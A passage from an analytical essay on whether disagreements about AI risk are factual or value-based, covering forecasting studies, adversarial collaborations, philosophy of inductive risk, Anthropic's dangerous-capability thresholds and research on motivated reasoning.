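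The question about METR can't resolve as "no" before the end of 2030. Most of the expected agreement depends on the answer, so that result can't make Yael less worried for another four years.

### Whether the study measured values

Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure participants' values. The forecasting questions they list call for probabilities or dates, not judgments about how bad an outcome would be or what anyone should do about it. Several cruxes concern policies, but participants only predicted whether governments would adopt them.

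Blake and Yael gave probabilities of 0.2% and 22.9% for the same event, defined in advance, which helps isolate the empirical dispute. If they answered the question as written, neither number depends on how much they would mind the extinction of humanity. They disagree in belief, and their forecasts are incompatible whatever their attitudes.

But the study can't show that values play no part in the wider argument. The researchers chose people because their forecasts differed, so they were bound to find a gap in forecasts, but they could have found a gap in values only by asking about it. Two people who both put the risk at 5% but disagreed about whether faster cures would justify it would not have been selected as opponents. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that people argue about AI risk mainly because they expect different outcomes.

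Values may also have influenced the forecasts themselves. The researchers mention motivated reasoning as a possible reason why so much discussion changed so little, though they didn't test for it. Deciding which outcomes to ask about also required value judgements, even where many people would agree with them. The study's rules counted it as a catastrophe if flourishing AI successors replaced humanity against its will, but not if every human chose to become a digital being, although biological humans would then cease to exist. Some participants also said they wouldn't necessarily mind AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future.

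The best evidence about participants' values comes from remarks they volunteered. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," Gus wrote on behalf of the sceptics. Blake, who gave a 1.5% chance of AI killing at least 60% of humanity, called that low but "exceptionally worrisome". In the closing survey, sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that one of the best arguments for concern was precaution, the idea that a danger this extreme deserves great caution even if it is unlikely. This argument is about how probable a danger must be to justify action, so a person can accept it without raising their forecast.

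These remarks suggest that at least some sceptics were as protective of humanity as their opponents and might have supported some of the same precautions. They don't show that the sceptics would have acted on their own forecasts of existential catastrophe. The median sceptic's forecast was 0.12%, and a person who finds a 1% risk intolerable may be able to live with one about an eighth as large. The sceptics also didn't name a precaution, and the risk needed to justify one depends on the precaution. The researchers could have asked all 22 participants how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they supported compulsory safety tests, and before they supported a ban. Similar answers from the two groups would have been good evidence that they disagreed mainly about the forecast.

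## What other joint work by opponents has achieved

The two groups in the 2023 study ended almost as far apart as they began, which is common when opponents work together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked participants in adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics, how the work had gone. They wrote to 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Three of the 29 had been arbiters, neutral members who help the two sides settle disputes.

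In this small sample, ten people (34%) said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, seven (24%) said that nobody had, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of the twelve said they had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. Perhaps the winners were more willing to answer the survey, or perhaps people interpret even jointly designed experiments in their own favour.

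Participants mostly thought the joint work had produced better research. Most rated it above their other publications, and nobody rated it below. It took longer because they had to justify every choice of method to someone who might object. Still, one participant found this much less confrontational than the usual exchange of articles and replies. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances.

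These are people's judgements of their own work, and everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. Isch and colleagues heard from nobody whose collaboration had collapsed, so the survey can't show how often opponents complete the joint projects they start.

### How opponents made their questions testable

Much of the benefit seems to come before anyone collects data, when the opponents have to agree on what to measure. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, whether the two are alike, or whether people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view. They listed 44 existing measures of rigidity and removed any that one of them considered flawed. The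 only measure left was how far people revise a belief when they see evidence about it.

The team then tested political statements on about 2,000 Americans to find balanced pairs. One pair matched the claim that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents with the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. The team also picked sources of evidence that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. A moderator who had not taken a side in print did the analysis.

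Across two studies with 6,181 Americans in total, self-described conservatives revised their beliefs slightly less than liberals, and people at the extremes revised theirs slightly less than moderates. A typical difference in ideology (one standard deviation) went with a difference of at most about 1.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The opponents agreed on these numbers but accepted that supporters of two rival views could both cite them, one side because the difference between conservatives and liberals was fairly consistent and the other because it was close to zero. The team had deliberately not decided beforehand how large a difference would matter, and they could not settle this from the data afterwards because it is partly a value judgement.

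The Cogitate Consortium, a collaboration on consciousness, tied two rival theories to more specific predictions. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends mainly on areas towards the back. The researchers, whose results appeared in *Nature* in 2025, recorded the brain activity of 256 people while showing them pictures for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Supporters of global workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers did not find the lasting synchrony, and mostly did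 not find the second burst. Each theory failed a test its own supporters had accepted, but neither side gave up its theory.

In both projects, the rival views implied different results on the same measurement, and the results came within a few years. Nobody can run such an experiment on human extinction. The best substitute is probably a near-term event that one side considers much more likely than the other does. Two groups of writers on AI looked for such an event.

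### The joint essay of November 2025

In July 2025, CSET hosted a workshop attended by Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. With Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, they spent two days looking for predictions about the next few years on which they firmly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an essay about what they agreed on, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Arvind Narayanan joined them in revising it. The magazine Asterisk published the essay that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

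It lists eleven points of agreement. Several mention "strong AGI", which the six writers define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. The last column gives the disagreement the writers acknowledge on each point.

| Point of agreement | Kind of claim | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology | Forecast | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
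| 2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Conditional forecast | Whether a company could build it in the laboratory |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Forecast | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| 4. In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks, and strong AGI probably won't have arrived | Forecast | How long the failures will last |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Forecast | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
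| 6. Nobody has solved alignment | Present fact | Whether other safeguards could control much stronger AI |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems | Prescriptive | Whether people might hand over control later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8. Developers should disclose their safety measures and accept audits | Prescriptive | None given |
| 9. Governments should build the expertise to follow AI | Prescriptive | None given |
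| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Evaluative | None given |
| 11. A secret, rapid jump in AI's abilities would be bad, and governments should watch for one | Evaluative and prescriptive | Whether AI that improves AI would cause such a jump |

The second point is nearly true by the definition of "strong AGI". The agreement on audits and government expertise is more useful. Both are much less burdensome than a ban, so they can be worth having under either side's forecast.

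The fourth point hides a large disagreement behind the word "probably". Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, and they agreed "only barely" that it would not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. Someone who gives strong AGI before 2029 a 40% chance and someone who gives it 2% can both sign a statement that it probably won't happen. But if it does happen, observers should trust the first person's view of AI much more, because that person thought it twenty times as likely. The workshop might have found its test if the participants had compared probabilities as well as predictions.

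### How the shared forecasts have fared

The forecast about benchmarks has done well. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues wrote in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI models had started to saturate most major benchmarks. The joint essay had also allowed that AI might beat the best humans on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

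The essay's forecast about science has been less accurate. All six writers expected that in early 2029 AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science". On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published that month by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that one of Anthropic's models found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast was wrong more than two years before its date.

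If "science" means finding out about nature, the evidence is less clear. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 of its AI agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. In October, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said the finding was essentially the same as one in unpublished work his former team in Copenhagen had shared with Claude. He also suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The essay carefully defines "strong AGI" but doesn't define "independently" or "new science", so its writers could still argue about whether this case counts.

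Nobody can yet score the forecast that strong AGI won't arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* group has since moved towards earlier dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

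Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. They meant roughly the point at which a company would choose to have only AI researchers over the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is narrower than strong AGI, so it doesn't strictly contradict the joint essay. But the *AI 2027* group also expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's forecast that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025.

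When people with opposite views of AI both accept a forecast, that is sometimes a good reason to trust it more, since opponents have a motive to find each other's mistakes. But they are less likely to notice a mistake that they share. The opponents here had all formed their views on much the same evidence, and none of them objected to the sentence about new science. In the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, despite disagreeing about extinction.

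### What the two groups have argued since

The two groups have moved further apart on policy. In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, they want the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify. This is a far more demanding precaution than anything in the joint essay. Kokotajlo also wants AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", which builds on the essay's call for disclosure.

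Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise people whose main plan for keeping society safe is to slow the growth of AI's abilities. They still think that slow-changing institutions will limit AI's effects, but they want to reform those institutions. For example, if AI designs drugs faster, they would ask how to make clinical trials faster too. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

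In the joint essay, the writers said they were still working together on metrics that would show early which of their two futures was arriving. No joint metrics seem to have appeared by early December 2026, although each group has developed measures of its own. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two measures to their forecasting model: AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up their software engineers. They prefer the second, and extrapolate the speed-up until it reaches the level they would expect of an automated coder.

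Narayanan and Kapoor helped set up CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who test AI on long, messy tasks. Its members have a range of expectations about AI, but none of them wrote *AI 2027*. In one CRUX project, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the two papers the agents wrote and clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money. When automated reviewers criticised their work, they added caveats instead of changing the research.

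Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a second model and saw much the same failures, so the result probably wasn't specific to one model.

Kapoor and colleagues cited these rejections as evidence that AI can't yet do open-ended research. On the same day, Lifland and colleagues cited a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Both findings could be correct, because an assistant that can't plan a project may still save a researcher months of work. The groups disagree about which finding is the better guide to what comes next. They would need a joint metric on which they expect different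 results. For instance, both groups could forecast how many of the next twenty papers in such a test will pass peer review by the end of 2027, and say beforehand how each result would change their views.

### RAND's diagnosis

In March 2026, five analysts at RAND, an American research institute, proposed making these debates more productive by concentrating on shared aims. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of their report, describes a polarised debate between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. Yuan says this debate obscures the more important question of how humanity can keep the ability to direct its own future.

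Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs arrangements for living alongside it in which people keep "meaningful agency", and an international security system stable enough for rival powers to build those arrangements. They hope that designing both will turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies. According to Yuan, they think even the United States and China could cooperate this far, because neither wants to lose control of its own future.

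This remedy asks people to agree on an aim, whereas the joint essay mostly began with forecasts. It could work for people like Kokotajlo and Narayanan, who both want humans to stay in charge but disagree about how soon AI might make that difficult. They would still need to agree on how much to spend on the security system and how quickly, which depends on the forecasts they dispute. The remedy is less useful for people who, like Richard Sutton, would be proud to see AI succeed humanity, because they may not share the aim. "Meaningful agency" is also a thick term. If a government lets AI run its economy but can vote to switch it off, one negotiator might think it still has meaningful agency and another might think it has already lost it.

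## Whether facts and values can be kept apart

Sorting the senator's claims into empirical and evaluative ones is useful only if people can judge the empirical claims without relying on the evaluative ones. Many philosophers of science doubt that scientists can always do this, mainly because of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Psychologists add that feelings and loyalties affect what people believe, whether or not they should.

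### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought the usual arguments for values in science were weak. A researcher who studies cancer because cancer is terrible has made a value judgement, but only about what to study. The research itself could still be free of values. Rudner's own argument is about the research itself:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
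2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work. Rudner compares a test for a poison in a drug with a test for defects in a batch of belt buckles. A 1% chance of error might be acceptable for the buckles but far too high for the drug. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project physicists needed to be that their first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

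Rudner put the value judgement at the end of an inquiry, when a scientist accepts the result. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found value judgements at earlier stages too. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats for two years. Pathologists have since examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. For the 1990 count, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists settled disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin limits as a result of that count.

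Some growths are borderline. A pathologist who calls them all harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then expose the public to too much dioxin, while one who calls them all malignant will raise false alarms, and companies may pay for unnecessary controls. Hiding which rats received dioxin would only partly help, because high doses damage the liver in ways that a pathologist can see. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but one with only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

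Douglas gives values an indirect role, in deciding how much evidence to demand and which way to lean in a doubtful case. She doesn't think that values are evidence, since wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. A doctor must decide whether to inoculate a child with it, and a vet whether to inoculate a pet monkey. A standard of evidence strict enough for the child would be too strict for the monkey, so no single verdict on the vaccine's safety is right for both. Jeffrey would have the laboratory report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

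Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, so the same argument applies to that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble science as people know it, in which physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

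Philosophers still disagree about this exchange. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* strengthens Rudner's answer for scientists who advise governments, while Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* offers a new defence of Jeffrey.

Jeffrey's position seems stronger when applied to forecasts. If Ben says he is 10% confident of a catastrophe, he is expressing a state of mind and needn't have established that 10% is the correct figure. But values still influence how long he thinks before answering, because whether more thought is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group's median answer to one question fell by more than half when they thought for an hour instead of ten minutes.

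### Hedged claims

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, offers scientists another way to avoid value judgements, which is to weaken a claim until the evidence establishes it beyond reasonable doubt. They might give a range, show how the result changes under different assumptions, or say only that something is possible. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a different kind of statement for each. He proposes this because he wants elected institutions to choose a society's goals, and he worries that experts will choose them instead if their findings have moral assumptions built in.

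Douglas objected that scientists can also be wrong about how uncertain they are, and that dismissing this second uncertainty as unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz replies that some hedged claims are so weak that no practical doubt about them remains. He wants scientific advice to be as certain as the statement that coal burns.

Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, think this standard would leave policymakers with very little useful information. A climate scientist might have to report that average temperatures will change by somewhere between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. An AI tester could similarly report that a new model might help somebody build a weapon, which is also true of many library books. Ward and Creel also cite other philosophers' objections that deciding which doubts are reasonable requires a value judgement, and that scientists can be uncertain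 even about what is possible. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* disputes Betz's main example. Ward and Creel still want scientists to hedge in many cases, because hedging can keep a public claim from depending on standards that much of the public doesn't share.

### Which premises survive

The second premise holds, since nobody in this dispute thinks evidence is ever complete. The third and fourth hold for any plain verdict, such as "this vaccine is safe". The first premise is weak. Some people do have to give verdicts, such as the engineer who signs off a bridge, but a forecaster can give a probability instead.

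A forecaster should also avoid building caution into the number. Suppose Ada believes that a catastrophe has a 2% chance but reports 6%, because underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating it. A minister whose threshold for acting is 4% will now act, but would not have acted at 2%. The minister's threshold already allowed for how terrible a catastrophe would be, so Ada has counted the same concern twice. Sikorski (2024) raises a related worry about research in *Values, bias and replicability*, arguing that anyone who lets values help justify hypotheses will also have to accept biased methods of the kind that have produced so many unrepeatable results.

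Douglas's extension of the argument is harder to answer than Rudner's original, because pathologists have to classify the slides before anyone can calculate the probability that dioxin causes cancer. Scientists could report the result under all three counts, as Betz would recommend, but a large study involves hundreds of such choices, and the scientists may not notice many of them.

Forecasting AI also requires similar choices, such as how to define AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) applies inductive risk to this choice, arguing that social and political values should influence it because it could have large social effects. But once people have chosen a definition, whether a system that meets it arrives by 2030 doesn't depend on anyone's values.

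The argument shows that values help determine verdicts and some of the data behind forecasts, but not that a forecast is a disguised value judgement.

### Declaring a model dangerous

AI companies have to give verdicts. Before releasing a model, a company tests whether it has dangerous abilities, and a result past some cut-off triggers stronger safeguards. The tester can make two mistakes. A false alarm imposes a cost F, such as useful biology questions that the model refuses to answer. Missing a dangerous model imposes a cost M. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, treating it as safe has an expected cost of q × M, and treating it as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. The tester should therefore treat it as dangerous if:

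q > F / (F + M)

Suppose the evidence puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 10%. A company that considers missing a dangerous model three times as bad as raising a false alarm will call a model dangerous only if that probability is above 25%, so it reports that this one is safe. A regulator that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm has a cut-off of 1%, so it reports that the model is dangerous. They agree about the evidence, but anyone who reads only their verdicts will think they disagree about the model.

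In May 2025, Anthropic described a test of this kind in the system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude averaged 63% and the other 25%, a ratio of 2.53, which Anthropic calls "uplift".

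| Uplift | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|
| 2.8 or less | Keeps risk at acceptable levels |
| 5 or more | Creates significant additional risk |
| 2.53 (measured) | Too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards |

Anthropic attributes the first two lines of this table to its "threat analysis", which makes them sound like findings. An analyst could find out how much a given uplift adds to the risk. But analyzing threats can't show that the added risk is acceptable, because that depends on what people gain from the model and who bears the danger. Anthropic doesn't quantify the harm it would accept in its account of the trial.

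The measured uplift was below the acceptable line, yet Anthropic didn't clear the model, and one good reason is that the groups were small. Both averages had a margin of 13 points, so if the true figures were at opposite ends of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4, so the trial as measured could not have reached the upper line. Other tests were more worrying. On one of two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 line for triggering the stricter safeguards. But everyone in the planning trial made mistakes that would have ruined the plan.

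Anthropic then released the model under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote its explanation that the step was "precautionary and provisional" because it could not clearly rule out the danger. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* adds that company policy allows it to use a higher standard than it is sure it needs. Anthropic put Rudner's third premise into practice by asking whether it could rule the danger out rather than whether it could prove it, and so treated missing a real danger as a worse mistake than a false alarm. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company wasn't certain the model posed a severe risk.

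In 2026 Anthropic had to apply a higher cut-off, CB-2, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It later put Mythos 5.1 below the same cut-off "with some uncertainty". So doubt led to the stricter category in 2025 but not in 2026. The decisions may be consistent, because the evidence of danger may have been weaker in 2026 or the stricter safeguards more burdensome. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how Anthropic weighed the risk of unnecessary safeguards against the risk of inadequate ones.

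*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below the cut-off. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Much like Douglas's pathologists, those experts had to judge borderline cases, and readers don't know which way they leaned.

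### Stating the value judgement openly

Anthropic could have split its 2025 verdict into three statements: the model's scores, the probability that the model would substantially help a real attacker, and how many needless restrictions the company would accept to avoid missing one dangerous model. A biologist could then dispute the second, and a vaccine researcher whose questions Claude refuses could dispute the third. A regulator with different priorities could keep the first two and replace the third.

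*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI companies mostly use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk, instead of stating how likely and how severe a harm they will accept. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, complain that companies chose their cut-offs ad hoc and with little justification. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would start from expected harm, which they calculate for each route to an attack:

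Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Invented figures can show what the cut-off of 2.8 might mean in deaths. Suppose that terrorists attempt two biological attacks a year, that each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year. A model that multiplied the chance of success by 2.8 would add 360 expected deaths a year, and someone would have to defend calling that acceptable. With a tenth as many attempts, it would add 36. Anthropic warns that written plans are a poor guide to real attacks, so an uplift of 2.8 in the trial might raise the chance of a real attack succeeding by far less. Whether it would is an empirical question, and separating it from the question of how many deaths are acceptable allows different people to work on each.

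Stating figures openly can also show how much depends on a choice that seems technical, such as which baseline to use. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion. A rule that let a model increase cybercrime by 1% would therefore permit $5 billion of extra harm under the first baseline and $166 million under the second.

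For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too weak to support any number. A company in that position still has to decide what to do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends "good, not perfect" cut-offs that err on the side of safety. Many people would agree, but this is also a value judgement, and it doesn't settle how far to err. Legislators can settle part of that question, and voters who disagree with their choice can complain to them. California's law on advanced AI, for example, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

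### Feelings and hopes

Inductive risk would be a problem even for perfectly rational scientists. Real people also let values influence their beliefs without meaning to. One example is the affect heuristic, in which people judge a technology by how they feel about it. If they like it, they tend to think its benefits are high and its risks low, although a technology can be high in both.

In a study published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson gave people messages about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each message described either the benefits or the risks as high or low. People who read that the benefits were high tended to conclude that the risks were low, although the message hadn't mentioned risks. In another experiment, the negative correlation between people's judgements of risk and benefit was stronger when they had to answer quickly.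 In 2022, Emir Efendić and colleagues reported the same overall pattern after repeating the message experiment with more than 1,000 people.

If people judge AI the same way, someone who hears that it will cure cancer may think it less likely to escape control. Yet a system that can cure cancer could well be harder to control than one that can't. The effect also works in reverse, so someone frightened by talk of extinction may underestimate what AI will do for medicine.

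Wishful thinking is the tendency to consider an outcome more likely because one wants it. Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2012) asked American football fans to predict the winner of a single game and promised them either $5 or $50 for a correct answer. Fans of a team were much more likely than neutral fans to predict that it would win, even when a correct answer would earn them $50. But Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu looked for the effect in several experiments, reported in "The elusive wishful thinking effect" (1995), and found little evidence of it.

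Fear may distort people's judgment of facts more than hope does. Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising those patterns, especially when they were ambiguous. The bias disappeared when the patterns could lead to winning money instead. This suggests that frightened people may underestimate the risk from AI. But a shock in a laboratory comes within moments, and people may react differently to a catastrophe that might happen in 2060.

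In a German survey, Philipp Brauner and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people to rate 71 possible AI developments, from medicine to warfare, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Perceived risks and benefits together explained 96.5% of the variation in value between developments. Perceived likelihood had no significant relationship with value, so people as a group did not simply expect what they liked. This is mildly encouraging for separating forecasts from preferences, but group averages can hide bias in individuals. If enthusiasts overestimate the chance of a development they want and opponents underestimate it, the two errors may cancel out. Field's survey of AI researchers did compare individuals. Those who saw AI as controllable wanted AGI sooner, but either wishful thinking or sensible reasoning could explain this.

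### Group membership

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to adopt the factual beliefs that suit the values of their group. In a well-known experiment, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers. Some people read that it came from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
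| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but the cream looks effective because most of its users got better. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. In some versions, the researchers swapped the column headings to reverse the correct answer.

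Political views made a large difference when the table was about guns. People who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it supported their side than if it contradicted their side. Among people who were bad with numbers, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning skills to protect their group's beliefs.

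That conclusion has not held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. Tappin and colleagues have pointed out that such experiments cannot easily separate the effects of political loyalty from those of prior belief. Someone who has good evidence that handgun bans work should be suspicious of a table showing the opposite, and might check it more carefully for that reason alone.

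This matters for AI because everyone in the debate has prior beliefs. A safety researcher who looks hard for flaws in a reassuring experiment may be defending their group's position, or may just have read about many alarming experiments. Researchers could adapt Kahan's design by giving people in both camps the same table, telling some that it shows whether a safety method worked and others that it shows whether a skin cream worked. To address Tappin's objection, they would also have to ask people beforehand what they expected the table to show.

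### Financial interest

People may adjust both their forecasts and their values to suit their financial interests. In experiments that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran in the 1990s, pairs of students negotiated over a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same documents. Before negotiating, they predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and said what they thought would be fair. Students playing the motorcyclist gave higher figures for both than students playing the driver.

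When students learned their roles before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. The bias apparently arose while they were interpreting the evidence, as it might with a borderline slide.

Employees of AI companies own shares that could make them rich, so they have a motive to believe that their work is safe and that AI will soon be powerful. Safety researchers have a motive to believe the danger is real, because their expertise would be less valuable if it weren't, and many of them depend on funders who are worried about extinction. Academics who have criticised AI as hype for ten years would lose standing if it transformed the economy. Friends and colleagues reinforce these motives, because a person who changes their mind may damage those relationships.

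None of these motives shows that anyone is wrong. If a salaried safety researcher and a shareholder disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from their incomes. Motives are a reason to check a person's evidence more carefully, and to look for people whose views go against their own interests.

### What each doubt means for a structured format

Someone who says that facts and values can't be separated may mean that the distinction is meaningless, that it is blurred in practice, or that people mix the two. These claims have different consequences for a structured format, meaning a procedure with rules about which kind of claim is discussed, by whom and when.

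People can usefully distinguish facts from values. Thick terms such as "safe", which both describe and evaluate, are the usual evidence offered that the distinction is meaningless. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used them to attack the idea that every statement is either purely factual or purely evaluative, but he didn't deny that the distinction can be useful. If it were meaningless, a structured format would be pointless, because a moderator could never tell which session a claim belonged in. People also couldn't say what they would recommend if they held their opponent's probability, as the swap test requires, and Robin Hanson couldn't have said what he would recommend if he held different values.

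The claim that the line between facts and values is blurred is well supported, at least for verdicts and for data that need interpretation. It would rule out a format that promised value-free facts, such as one in which a panel of scientists certifies a model as "not dangerous" and leaves only the politics to others. A more modest format could still work if it required experts to give probabilities where they can, to state which error they were trying to avoid where they can't, and to let other participants challenge that choice. Participants would sometimes have to return to a factual question after discussing values, because someone had noticed a cut-off they would have set differently.

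Evidence that people mix facts and values makes a structured format more useful, just as pathologists' preferences make it useful to hide which rats received the dioxin. The students who read the documents before learning their roles reached agreement more often, although nobody had told them to be objective. People arguing about AI already know their roles, so a format can't copy that experiment exactly, but it can have them make forecasts before anyone mentions a policy.

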